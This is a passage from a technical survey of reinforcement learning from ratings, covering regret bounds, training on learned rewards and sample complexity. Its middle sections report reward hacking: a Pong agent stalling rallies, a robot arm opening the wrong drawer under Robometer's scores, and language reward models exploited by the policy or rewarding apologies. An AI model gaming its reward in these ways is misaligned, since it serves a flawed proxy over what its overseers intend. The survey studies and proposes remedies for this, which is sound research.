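The best policy may need memory even when the score $w^{*\top}\phi(\tau)$ is a sum over steps, because $\mu$ is curved. Suppose the robot reaches the same square with a score so far of either 3 or −3, each with probability 1/2. It can then finish safely, which adds 0, or gamble, which adds 2 or −2 with equal probability.

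| Score so far | Chance of "good" if safe | Chance of "good" if it gambles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| −3 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

The robot should play safe when it is ahead and gamble when it is behind, which gives it a 0.545 chance of a good label. Any policy that depends only on the square has a 0.5 chance. The robot only needs to remember its running score. Playing safe and gambling give the same expected score, so an agent maximising the sum would not benefit from memory.

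The right objective depends on what the label means. If "good" means that the laundry is folded, the agent should maximise the chance of "good". If the label is only a noisy sign of a hidden return, the agent should use it to estimate the step rewards and then maximise their sum, for which a Markov policy is enough. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes the second approach, with one good-or-bad label for each of $m$ equal segments of a run.

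Chatterji and colleagues' algorithm estimates $w^*$ by logistic regression and the transition probabilities by counting. It then follows the policy that looks best when every uncertain quantity gets the benefit of the doubt, so it keeps trying trajectories it knows little about. Regret here means the expected number of good labels lost over $N$ runs, compared with the best policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with $N$, it is with high probability at most of order

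$$\Big[H\sqrt{(H+|S|)\,|S||A|} + H^2 + \sqrt{\kappa d}\,\big(d^3 + B^{3/2}\big)\Big]\sqrt{N},$$

where $H$ is the length of a run, $d$ the number of features and $B$ a known limit on the size of $w^*$. The average loss per run therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$.

The constant $\kappa$ is the largest possible value of $1/\mu'$, and it grows like $e^B$. When nearly every run gets the same label, a label gives little information about the score. The slope of $\mu$ is 0.25 at a score of 0 but only 0.0066 at 5. Liu and colleagues find a similar factor, $e^{H r_{\max}/(2m)}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest step reward and $m$ is the number of labels per run, and prove that some such factor is unavoidable. With $H r_{\max} = 10$, their factor is about 148 for one label per run and 2.7 for five.

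The bound shows that learning is possible, but it is far too loose to estimate how many runs the agent needs. A garden with three states, three actions and four steps would have 36 features if each combination of state, action and step had its own. With $d = 36$, the term $d^{3.5}\sqrt N$ alone exceeds $N$, the most the agent could lose, until $N$ reaches tens of billions. The result also requires known features, since an agent searching blindly for a single successful sequence of actions may need a number of runs exponential in $H$.

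The algorithm may also be impractical to run, because it searches over policies that depend on the full history. Chatterji and colleagues give an efficient version for features that add up over steps, which also assumes that some policy can explore every direction of the feature space. This version replaces the history with three running totals, rounded to a grid: the score, the uncertainty about the score and the uncertainty about the transitions. It also explores at random in a slowly shrinking share of runs, which raises the regret to order $N^{2/3}$.

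### More than two levels

Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, extend the model to $K$ levels with a softmax,

$$P(y = i \mid \tau) = \frac{e^{w_i^{*\top}\phi(\tau)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K-1} e^{w_j^{*\top}\phi(\tau)}}, \qquad i = 0, \dots, K-1,$$

and maximise the expected level, $\sum_i i\,P(y = i \mid \tau)$. With two levels this is the logistic model, with $w^* = w_1^* - w_0^*$. With more, each level has its own weights, so the model doesn't assume that the levels are in any order. The objective, however, treats the level numbers as quantities, as regression on class numbers does. The best policy may again need memory.

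Elahi and colleagues assume known features and, unlike Chatterji and colleagues, known transition probabilities. Their theorem gives regret of order $\sqrt N$, up to logarithmic factors, with a leading constant proportional to $K e^{8B}/\lambda$. $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue, over all runs so far, of a matrix that measures how much the observed features reveal about the weights. The theorem requires $\lambda$ to be positive.

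As defined in the paper, $\lambda$ is always zero. Adding the same vector to all $K$ weight vectors multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor. The predictions therefore stay the same, so the weights can't be uniquely determined from any data, and the matrix has a zero eigenvalue in that direction. Fixing $w_0$ at zero would remove this ambiguity.

A second, more serious gap concerns exploration. Chatterji and colleagues' algorithm gives a larger bonus to trajectories with unfamiliar features, which makes the agent explore. Elahi and colleagues add the same bonus to every trajectory, up to a cap at the top level, so the bonus doesn't steer the agent toward unfamiliar ones. Their theorem therefore has to assume that the runs will be informative, whereas Chatterji and colleagues prove that their algorithm learns enough.

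In Elahi and colleagues' main experiment, an agent had 50 steps to collect three coins on an 8-by-8 grid and reach a goal while avoiding a danger square. It received simulated feedback with four or six levels. They report that it learned an optimal policy within 6,000 runs, and more slowly when they replaced some of the feedback with random levels. But they searched only among Markov policies, so the experiment doesn't show how much an agent would gain by remembering which coins it had collected.

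## Training a policy on the learned reward

Once an algorithm has fitted a reward model to the ratings, finding a policy with a high predicted return,

$$\hat J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \, \hat r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The difficulty is that the optimiser looks for whatever behaviour the model scores highly, including behaviour that it scores highly by mistake.

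### Rating first, then training

In the offline setting, the work happens in a fixed order:

1. The teacher receives recorded trajectories and returns a rating class for each.
2. A fitting algorithm receives the rated trajectories and returns the reward model $\hat r$.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm receives $\hat r$ and access to the environment, and returns a policy.

Kharyal and colleagues use soft actor-critic (SAC) for the third step. SAC trains a critic to estimate the return that will follow each action, and an actor, which is the policy, to make actions with high estimates more likely.

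The third step can use stored data if letting an untrained agent act is too expensive or dangerous. The standard method is to label every step in a fixed dataset with the reward model, then train a policy on the labeled data with an off-the-shelf offline algorithm. *Beyond Reward* (2023) describes this method for pairwise preferences. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), the trajectories shown to the teacher are also picked from the fixed dataset. Its agents learned some tasks that the stored data didn't explicitly show.

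If people give feedback only at the start of training, the reward model may capture only part of the goal. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that an agent trained this way on the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

### Rating while training

In the online setting, the teacher keeps rating as the agent learns. One round of the loop looks like this:

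| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Current policy, environment | New trajectories, which join a store of experience |
| Select | Recent trajectories, reward model | A few segments for the teacher |
| Rate | The selected segments | Rating classes, which join $\mathcal{D}$ |
| Refit | All ratings so far | Updated reward model |
| Relabel | Stored experience, updated reward model | The same experience with new rewards |
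| Train | Relabelled experience | Updated policy, which acts in the next round |

In Kharyal and colleagues' online experiments, the simulated teacher rated 10 segments per session in most tasks and 20 in the humanoid task. Each segment was 50 steps long, and the agent took one or two million steps in total.

Each refit of the reward model changes the reward the policy is trained on, as *B-Pref* (2021) points out. This is a particular problem for algorithms such as SAC that store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. Each stored step includes a state, an action, a reward and the next state, so after a refit the buffer would mix rewards from the old model with rewards from the new one.

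The solution is to recompute every stored reward after each refit of the reward model. This needs no new ratings or environment steps, because refitting changes only the reward in each entry. Kharyal and colleagues do this, as do White and colleagues and the preference methods they build on. Recomputing the rewards doesn't fully stop the target from moving, because the critic's estimates reflect the old rewards until further training corrects them.

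A reward model learned online may also work only for the agent it was trained alongside. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues study "relearning failures", in which a learned reward fails when researchers reuse it to train a new agent from scratch. A likely reason is that the new agent explores differently and reaches states that the ratings never covered. In Kharyal and colleagues' offline experiments, new agents did learn from a finished reward model, but that model was trained on ratings that covered the whole course of another agent's training.

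### Where the regret comes from

Adding and subtracting the predicted returns of both policies splits the regret, $J^*(\pi^*) - J^*(\hat\pi)$, into three parts:

$$\underbrace{J^*(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)}_{\text{undervaluing the best policy}} + \underbrace{\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{optimisation error}} + \underbrace{\hat J(\hat\pi) - J^*(\hat\pi)}_{\text{overvaluing the learned policy}}.$$

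The optimisation error is positive if training stops at a policy that is worse than $\pi^*$ under the learned reward. The error is zero or negative if training finds the best policy under that reward.

Take the reward model with 1 for path, 0 for grass and 0.9 for flowerbeds, which ranks the rating classes of routes A to D correctly. Suppose that the path is out of reach and the robot must choose between GGGG and FFFF:

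| Route | Hidden return | Predicted return |
|---|---|---|
| GGGG | 0 | 0 |
| FFFF | −8 | 3.6 |

The robot crosses the flowerbeds, with a regret of 8. The model assigns the best route its correct value, so undervaluing that route contributes 0 to the regret. The optimisation error contributes 0 − 3.6 = −3.6, and overvaluing the learned policy contributes 3.6 + 8 = 11.6. A worse optimiser that missed FFFF would have done less damage.

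Overvaluation tends to grow with the power of the optimiser. The best policy $\pi^*$ doesn't depend on the reward model, so the model could overrate or underrate it. The learned policy is chosen for having the highest score, which can come from being good or from being overrated. Suppose that many routes are equally good and that the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The route with the highest score is then overrated by 1.5 on average if there are 10 routes, by 2.5 if there are 100 and by 3.9 if there are 10,000. The overrating grows because the optimiser selects from more errors, even though the model is equally accurate in each case.

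For routes of equal length, adding a constant to every step reward changes both policies' estimated returns by the same amount, so only the error in the difference between their returns matters. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) uses this to bound regret for language models. If the policy model is flexible enough, the regret is at most the reward model's largest error on the difference in reward between any two responses. A low average error on the rated data doesn't limit that maximum.

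### Low error with high regret

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) fit a linear reward to $n$ pairwise comparisons by maximum likelihood. They prove that the fitted weights converge to the true ones when the error is measured on the pairs in the data. But they construct a problem with only four actions in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every $n > 1$.

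A learned reward can have a small average error and still produce a bad policy. Suppose a teacher rates 1,000 routes through a garden and accidentally clicks "good" for the only one that goes through the hedge. One wrong rating in a thousand barely affects the average error, and rating another million routes that avoid the hedge would make the average even smaller. But a robot trained on the learned reward may still go through the hedge every time.

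Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimism. They consider every set of weights that is close enough to the estimate to be plausible, and value each policy by the least favourable one. For a linear reward this gives

$$\hat J_{\text{low}}(\pi) = \hat\theta^\top \bar\phi_\pi - f \, \big\| (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1/2} \, \bar\phi_\pi \big\|,$$

where $\bar\phi_\pi$ holds the policy's expected features relative to a fixed reference, $\Sigma$ records how much the comparisons varied in each feature direction, $f$ sets the size of the plausible region, and $\lambda$ is a small constant. The penalty is large for a policy with features that the comparisons rarely covered, such as a route through the hedge.

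With high probability, the true weights are in the plausible region, so the pessimistic value of a policy never exceeds its true value and the overvaluation term in the split above is at most zero. The optimisation error is also at most zero, because the algorithm picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value. The only term that can be positive is the amount by which the penalty undervalues the best policy, so the data have to cover what the best policy does, but not everything the optimiser might try. El Asri and colleagues' bound for numerical scores, which had no penalty, needed the data to cover both the best policy and the chosen one. In the four-action problem, the pessimistic policy's regret shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

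The exact calculation isn't practical for neural networks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that penalising the policy for drifting from its starting point, which is common in language-model training, works as a rough substitute. For ratings, Kharyal and colleagues describe an extra loss term that lowers the predicted reward of states and actions outside the rated data, but they didn't use it in their experiments.

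### Robots that open the wrong drawer

The overrated behaviour in the hedge example is rare in the data, but *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of overrating common behaviour. A simulated robot arm had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The researchers fine-tuned an existing policy on scores from Robometer, a reward model that judges camera images of a run against a written instruction. They did the same with RoboReward-8B, which rates runs from 1 to 5, and with the simulator's own measure of task completion.

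At the start, the robot opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of runs and failed by opening the upper one in 14.1%. After training, these rates had changed by the following numbers of percentage points:

| Reward used in training | Correct drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measure of completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 95% intervals are roughly ±3 to ±5 points, so the extra wrong-drawer failures are well beyond what chance would explain. They also appeared on a physical arm, where the starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the policies trained on Robometer in 24.2%, and those trained on the simulator's measure in 10.0%.

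Training would have looked successful from the success rate alone, and the usual test of the reward model would not have raised concern either. Given a random success and a random failure from the starting policy, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong-drawer run, it did so only 54% of the time. The overall figure was high because most failures achieved almost nothing and were easy to score low.

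Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard model of cautious optimisation. Suppose that training maximises the expected score minus $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy $\pi_0$, which measures how much the distribution of trajectories has changed. The solution gives each trajectory a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(\tau)\, e^{\hat G(\tau)/\beta},$$

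with $\hat G(\tau)$ standing for the score of the run. When $\beta$ is large, the exponential is approximately $1 + \hat G(\tau)/\beta$, so the share of runs with outcome $c$ changes from $p_0(c)$ to about

$$p_0(c)\Big(1 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat G \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[\hat G]}{\beta}\Big).$$

An outcome therefore becomes more common if its average score is above the average of all runs. Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all runs 0.32, which implies about 0.18 for the remaining failures. Training replaced those low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer failures, even though Robometer scored successes slightly higher.

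Luo and colleagues used this explanation to make predictions for a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. The starting policy chose a cube by its position, so the alternative to stacking the decoy was stacking the red cube rather than doing nothing. They compared the average scores of these two outcomes for three arrangements of the cubes, and predicted that training would increase decoy stacking in only one. In that arrangement, decoy stacking rose from 20% to 69%, and in the other two it fell from 18% to zero. The rule's predictions were correct in all nine studies across both tasks, and the researchers made seven of them before training. Applying the rule takes between 120 and 512 runs of the starting policy, but someone has to know which failures to look for and label them.

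With strong optimisation, the highest scores matter more than the averages. In some runs on the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures scored highest, so the policy came to produce mostly those failures and its success rate fell.

Penalising the policy for leaving familiar behaviour helps little here, because that behaviour already included opening the wrong drawer. Luo and colleagues found that wrong-drawer failures increased steadily with distance from the starting policy, so gentler training only delayed them. Their solution changes the images given to the reward model. After each run, the simulator returns every object the instruction didn't name to its starting position and renders the images again, so that a wrong-drawer run seems to have changed little. Training on Robometer's scores for these images raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.9 points. The method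 requires a simulator during training, but the resulting policies also worked on the physical arm, with wrong-drawer failures in 10.8% of trials.

### Fresh ratings, ensembles and restarts

A more general remedy is to have the teacher rate the agent's current behaviour. The flowerbed robot walks FFFF, the teacher rates it bad, and the refitted model must score it below the neutral route PPGG. With path at 1 and grass at 0, the reward for a flowerbed step must fall from 0.9 to below 0.5. But the robot may still prefer flowers to grass. Rating GGGG as well would rule this out by forcing the flowerbed reward below −1, but a robot that only repeats its preferred route will never produce GGGG for the teacher to rate.

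In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated labelling on a small language model. A much larger model acted as the teacher, and its scores served as the hidden reward. In each of four rounds, the teacher compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers then fitted a new reward model and trained the policy on it for 6,000 steps.

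With a single round of labels, the hidden reward collapsed below zero once the policy moved far from its starting point. When the researchers restarted the policy in each round, the hidden reward stayed positive at the same distance in the fourth round, however they combined the old and new labels. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the newest labels or a fixed-size sample. Improvements got smaller after three rounds, and a small gap remained between the predicted and hidden rewards.

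Repairing the reward model with new labels doesn't necessarily repair the policy. Restarting from the original policy each round was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round failed to recover from early exploitation of the reward model, and their average hidden reward didn't rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this partly to lost randomness, since a policy has little to learn from when its answers barely vary.

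They also tried combining the reward models from different rounds. Averaging the scores of small reward models was no better than using the newest model alone. With reward models about twice as large, both averaging and taking the lowest score worked almost as well as pooling the labels. Taking the lowest score is a crude form of pessimism, because an answer scores well only if every model scores it well. Neither approach can correct a mistake that all the models share.

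These experiments used simulated preferences and models that are tiny by current standards, so the ranking of the methods may not carry over to people rating robots. Reward models for language do learn to reward odd features, however. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The paper proposes giving the reward model the policy's internal activations so that it can adapt as the policy changes. These activations differed markedly between eight responses that exploited the reward and eight normal ones.

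### Choosing what to rate

The teacher can rate only a small fraction of the agent's trajectories, so the algorithm must choose which ones to have rated. Designing an ideal one from scratch can be computationally intractable, and practical methods pick from those the agent has already produced.

White and colleagues train several reward models on the same ratings, and ask about the segment on which the models' predictions have the largest standard deviation. The models should disagree only where the ratings don't determine the reward. But disagreement is only a rough guide, because the loss doesn't fix the reward's zero point or scale. Suppose two models give 1 for path and 0 for grass, but one gives 0.4 for flowerbeds and the other gives −2. They disagree about FFFF (1.6 and −8) and agree about GGGG (0). If we shift and rescale both models so that path is 1 and flowerbeds are 0, they agree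 about FFFF and disagree about GGGG (−2.7 and 2.7). The loss is the same for both versions, but they lead to different questions. Normalising each model's returns before comparing them would remove the ambiguity.

R4, Kharyal and colleagues' method, favors high predicted returns instead. It keeps the 50 most recent trajectories, sorts them by predicted return, and draws a third of its selection from the top 30% and the rest from the remaining 70%. This "stratified sampling" is close to uniform, since a trajectory in the top group is only about 17% more likely to be picked than one below it. The preference is stronger in the next step, where R4 takes a 50-step segment from each selected trajectory, half the time at random and half the time the one with the highest predicted return. If the agent has found behavior that the learned reward overrates, the segment with the highest predicted return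 is likely to contain it, which gives the teacher a chance to correct the mistake.

R4 also collects ratings more often early in training. Early ratings correct the reward model's random starting values before the agent has learned much from them, and longer gaps later give the agent time to adapt to each new version of the model. Kharyal and colleagues removed the sampling rule and the schedule in three simulated tasks. In two of them, R4 did about as well without either. Using one was enough to maintain performance, and using both brought small but consistent gains. The competing methods did no better, and sometimes worse, with the same sampling rule and schedule, so these choices probably account for little of R4's advantage.

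The rating classes change during training too. With only one class for "bad", a teacher would keep giving the same rating early on, so the simulated teacher for the running Cheetah starts with nine classes for returns below 100. After the first 40 ratings, these merge into three, and the total falls from 17 to 10. Kharyal and colleagues didn't test R4 without this scheme. They varied the number of classes only in offline experiments, where it stayed fixed throughout a run.

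In *Active Reward Learning* (2014), Daniel, Viering and colleagues had a robot learn to grasp objects while a human expert rated some of its attempts. They used the policy's progress to choose which attempts to rate, favouring those whose ratings were likely to change what the robot would do next. This avoids a weakness of choosing by disagreement alone, which can take up the teacher's time with behaviour that the agent would never choose.

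### Learning without a separate reward model

It is possible to skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly from the ratings. Let $\psi$ be the policy's parameters and $c(\tau)$ the rating class. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the starting probability, the transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities, and only the last of these depend on $\psi$. The gradient of the average rating is therefore

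$$\nabla_\psi \, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\psi}[c(\tau)] = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\psi}\Big[(c(\tau) - b) \sum_t \nabla_\psi \log \pi_\psi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Subtracting a constant $b$, such as the average rating so far, reduces the noise without changing the expected value. The update makes every action in an above-average trajectory more likely and every action in a below-average one less likely.

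Routes A to D have ratings of 2, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.75. All four steps of PPPP get a weight of +1.25, and all four steps of PGGF get −0.75, including the sensible first step onto the path. Many more routes must be rated before it becomes clear which steps caused the low rating.

The method has no reward model for the agent to exploit, although the agent can still exploit the teacher's mistakes. It also works for ratings that no step reward could produce. But it maximises the average class number, so the arbitrary spacing between classes matters again, and it needs a rating for every trajectory it learns from. One of Luo and colleagues' training runs used 5,040 trajectories, more than most people would be willing to rate.

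Other direct methods learn from pairwise preferences. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) trains a policy to favour the behaviour that an AI model prefers. It argues that errors in a reward model spread to the critic and then to the policy. However, according to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, the regret of direct methods also depends on how badly their model fits the hidden reward.

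*Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* keeps the reward model but uses the rating classes again in the policy update. It summarises the trajectories in each class as a multivariate normal distribution, and does the same for the current policy's trajectories. The update trains the policy to increase the predicted return and to move its distribution away from that of every class except the highest. The weight on moving away is 1 for the worst class and roughly halves for each class above it.

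The paper's equations don't quite match this description. In them, the policy follows the gradient of the predicted return *minus* the weighted KL divergences from the lower classes, which would draw it towards bad behaviour. The printed formula for the divergence also has a sign error in the term for the distance between the means. The two errors cancel for the means but not for the spread of the distributions.

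In simulation, the method had a higher average return than White and colleagues' original method in 22 of 24 combinations of task and number of classes, with ten runs each, though many of the differences are within the margin of error. The largest reported gain, 226% for Quadruped with five classes, probably comes from a copying mistake, because the score of 742.05 ± 50.99 is identical to the one for Walker with four classes.

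Training the policy to move away from bad trajectories also reintroduces the credit assignment problem. A robot that walks well for forty steps and then falls may get a low rating, even though most of its actions are worth keeping. The penalty applies to the whole distribution of states and actions in the low-rated class, so the predicted reward has to move the policy back towards the good ones.

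## How many rated trajectories are needed

An engineered reward gives the agent a number at each of the $H$ steps in a run, while a rating gives it one number for the whole run. In both cases the goal is a policy with a high expected sum of step rewards, so an agent that learns from ratings should need more runs to reach it. Estimates of how many more range from a modest factor to more runs than anyone could collect.

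Many results bound the total regret over $K$ rated runs by a constant $c$ times $\sqrt K$. The average regret per run is then at most $c/\sqrt K$, so getting it below $\varepsilon$ takes about $c^2/\varepsilon^2$ runs. Halving the average regret requires four times as many ratings, and a $c$ ten times larger requires a hundred times as many.

### A score as a measurement of visit counts

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, study an agent that receives one score after each run, equal to the sum of its step rewards. The step rewards are random and lie between 0 and 1. If $d(s,a)$ is the number of times the run included action $a$ in state $s$, then

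$$\text{score} = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r^*(s,a) + \text{noise},$$

so each score is a noisy linear measurement of the unknown rewards. The agent estimates them by regularised least squares, as El Asri and colleagues did, with one weight for every combination of state and action.

If the agent knows the transition probabilities, it knows each policy's expected visit counts, $d_\pi$, and each policy's value is $d_\pi^\top r^*$. Choosing a policy is then a linear bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks a vector and observes its inner product with an unknown vector, plus noise. The learner has to balance picking vectors that seem to have high value against picking ones that would give it more information about the unknown vector.

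One of Efroni and colleagues' algorithms does this by optimism. It picks the policy that maximises

$$d_\pi^\top \hat r + \ell \sqrt{d_\pi^\top A^{-1} d_\pi}, \qquad A = \lambda I + \sum_k d_k d_k^\top,$$

where $d_k$ holds the visit counts of run $k$ and $\ell$ sets the size of the bonus. The square root is large for combinations of visits that past scores leave uncertain. Total regret is at most of order $|S||A|H\sqrt K$, ignoring logarithms. But finding the maximum is computationally hard in general, and dynamic programming doesn't help, because the bonus is not a sum over steps.

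Thompson sampling avoids this problem. The agent adds random noise to its estimated rewards, with more noise where it is less certain, and then follows the best policy for the noisy rewards. Finding that policy is an ordinary planning problem, so the algorithm is practical for small MDPs. Its regret bound is larger, at $(|S||A|)^{3/2} H\sqrt K$.

If the agent must also learn the transition probabilities, it adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The regression uses observed visits rather than expected ones, so errors in the estimated transitions don't distort it. The regret bound becomes $|S|^2|A|^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt K$ when $|S||A| \ge H$. With step rewards, the best possible regret is of order $H\sqrt{|S||A|K}$. For a garden with three states, three actions and four steps, the first expression is about 31 times the second, which corresponds to nearly 1,000 times as many runs. However,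 the larger figure is only an upper bound, and Efroni and colleagues leave open how much of the gap is unavoidable.

Another approach is to adjust the policy directly from the ratings, without estimating rewards. When exploration is difficult, the number of rated trajectories this requires can grow exponentially with the horizon $H$.

### Rating a run in pieces

A teacher could also score parts of each run. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) divides every run into $m$ segments of equal length and gives the agent one label per segment. Setting $m = 1$ gives one label per run, and $m = H$ gives one per step.

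When the label is the sum of the segment's rewards, using more segments barely helps. For known transitions, Du and colleagues prove an upper bound of order $|S||A|\sqrt{HK}$, which is a factor of $\sqrt H$ smaller than Efroni and colleagues' bound, and a lower bound of order $\sqrt{|S||A|HK}$. Both of Du and colleagues' bounds depend at most logarithmically on the number of segments.

Scoring segments of a run separately needn't make comparisons between policies more accurate. Suppose each step adds independent noise with variance 1. A score for a whole run of $H$ steps then has noise variance $H$. If the run is split into $m$ equal segments, each segment's score has noise variance $H/m$. But comparing two policies requires only their total returns, and adding up the segment scores to get a return brings the variance back to $H$. In an experiment with three states, five actions and 100 steps,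 regret stayed almost constant for small $m$ and fell slightly for large $m$.

Thumbs up or down is a different matter. Du and colleagues apply the logistic model to the sum of each segment's rewards, and the agent still tries to maximise total reward. The regret bound now contains the same factor that Liu and colleagues found,

$$\exp\left(\frac{H\, r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest size of a step reward. With $H = 20$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, the factor is about 22,000 for one label per run and 2.7 for ten. Since the number of runs grows with the square of the regret constant, these become about 485 million and 7.4, leaving aside factors that depend on $m$ less steeply. Du and colleagues also prove a lower bound with nearly the same exponent.

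The exponential arises because long segments make the label almost certain. Suppose each step earns 1 under the best policy and 0.9 under a slightly worse one. Over 20 steps the scores are 20 and 18, so the best policy gets a thumbs-down about once in 485 million runs and the other about once in 66 million, too rarely for the labels to distinguish the policies in practice. Cutting each run into ten segments gives segment scores of 2 and 1.8, which get a thumbs-down 11.9% and 14.2% of the time. A few thousand labels would be enough to detect that difference.

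More segments also mean more labels per run. If Du and colleagues' lower bound is a good guide to what is achievable, the best use of a fixed number of labels is to divide each run into about $m = H r_{\max}/2$ segments, which is ten in this example. Shorter segments would keep the labels mixed but would use too many of them on each run.

The result also depends on the teacher's cut-off, the total reward at which a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down are equally likely. In this model the cut-off stays at zero, however good the agent becomes. With a cut-off of 19, the teacher would give the 20-point run a thumbs-up 73% of the time and the 18-point run 27% of the time. Whole-run labels would then be informative, but the algorithm would have to know or learn the new cut-off.

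### The price of one noisy label

So far the agent has chosen its own runs. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) instead analyses a fixed dataset of $K$ runs from one policy. Step rewards lie between 0 and 1, and each run has a label $Y$ between 0 and $H$ whose average equals the run's return.

Their algorithm, OPAC (Outcome-based Pessimistic Actor-Critic), starts with a policy that acts at random. For the current policy $\pi$, it looks for a reward function $r$ and a value function $f$ that together minimise

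$$\sum_h \mathbb{E}\big[f(s_h, \pi) - f(s_h, a_h)\big] + \lambda\, \text{(Bellman error)} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Y - \sum_h r(s_h,a_h)\big)^2\Big],$$

with averages over the dataset. The last term fits the reward to the labels. The Bellman error measures how far $f$ is from being the future return that $r$ implies, and the first term makes $\pi$ look as bad as the data allow compared with the recorded actions. The algorithm then shifts the policy towards actions with higher values and repeats. In the end it picks one of the intermediate policies at random for each run.

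If the model classes are rich enough, OPAC's regret is at most of order $H^2\sqrt{C/K}$, ignoring logarithms. $C$ is the best policy's coverage coefficient, as in El Asri and colleagues' bound but computed for each action in each state at each step. About $H^4 C/\varepsilon^2$ runs are therefore enough for a regret of $\varepsilon$. Ren and Xie also prove that some problems with $C \le 2$ require on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ runs, whatever the algorithm. The corresponding lower bound for step rewards is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$, so they attribute the extra factor of $H$ to having only one label per run.

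The hard example is a chain with one state per step and two actions in each state. The better action is worth $(1+\Delta)/2$ and the other $(1-\Delta)/2$, and the recorded agent chose each with equal probability. There are no transitions to learn and coverage is good. But the label is always either 0 or $H$, with probabilities that make its expected value equal to the return. A 20-step run with a return of 11 gets a label of 20 with probability 0.55, and 0 otherwise.

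A rough calculation for this chain separates the effect of having one label from the effect of its noise. If $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance of the label used to compare two actions, $K$ runs can reveal a difference of about $\sigma/\sqrt K$ between them. Missing a difference of that size at all $H$ steps adds about $H\sigma/\sqrt K$ to the regret, so reducing the regret to $\varepsilon$ takes about $H^2\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$ runs.

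| Feedback | Noise variance | Order of runs needed | Multiple of the top row at $H = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reward of 0 or 1 at each step | 1/4 | $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 1 |
| The sum of those rewards | $H/4$ | $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ | 20 |
| One label of 0 or $H$ | $H^2/4$ | $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ | 400 |

On this chain, the gap between step rewards and Ren and Xie's labels is therefore a factor of $H^2$. Their factor of $H$ is smaller because it compares the worst case for each kind of feedback, and the chain isn't the worst case for step rewards. One factor of $H$ in the gap comes from replacing the sum of rewards with a much noisier label.

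The table also qualifies Du and colleagues' result. Splitting the sum into $m$ segment scores divides its noise variance by $m$, so learning the chain takes only $1/m$ as many runs, although the total number of scores stays the same. Segment scores can help here because the chain has a new state at every step, so longer runs mean more rewards to learn. Du and colleagues' upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt{|S||A|}$, so they don't rule out such a benefit.

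A human score is probably less noisy than a label of 0 or $H$, but its noise may grow with $H$ in the same way. If a teacher scores runs out of ten and is typically off by one point, the error is a tenth of the scale, however long the run is. On a scale from 0 to $H$, that error has a variance of $H^2/100$. The teacher then needs to score 1/25 as many runs as the bottom row of the table implies, but the number still grows like $H^4$.

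Ren and Xie extend OPAC to pairwise preferences by replacing the squared error with a logistic loss. The main term of the bound is still $H^2\sqrt{C/K}$, but it is multiplied by a factor that depends on the preference model and grows like $e^{\beta H/2}$, where $\beta$ is the teacher's reliability. The same exponential appears for thumbs up or down with one label per run.

For preferences, however, the constant reflects the worst pair, in which one run earns the maximum and the other earns nothing. A teacher with $\beta = 1$ who compares the runs worth 20 and 18 prefers the better one 88% of the time, so preferences can still distinguish two excellent runs when thumbs-up labels no longer can.

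### Goals that one mistake can ruin

All of this assumes that the goal is a sum. Ren and Xie also consider an all-or-nothing goal, in which a run is worth 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. They use the same chain, with one correct action at each step, and again the recorded agent acts at random. The expected regret of any algorithm is then at least

$$\tfrac14\big(1 - K\, 2^{1-H}\big)$$

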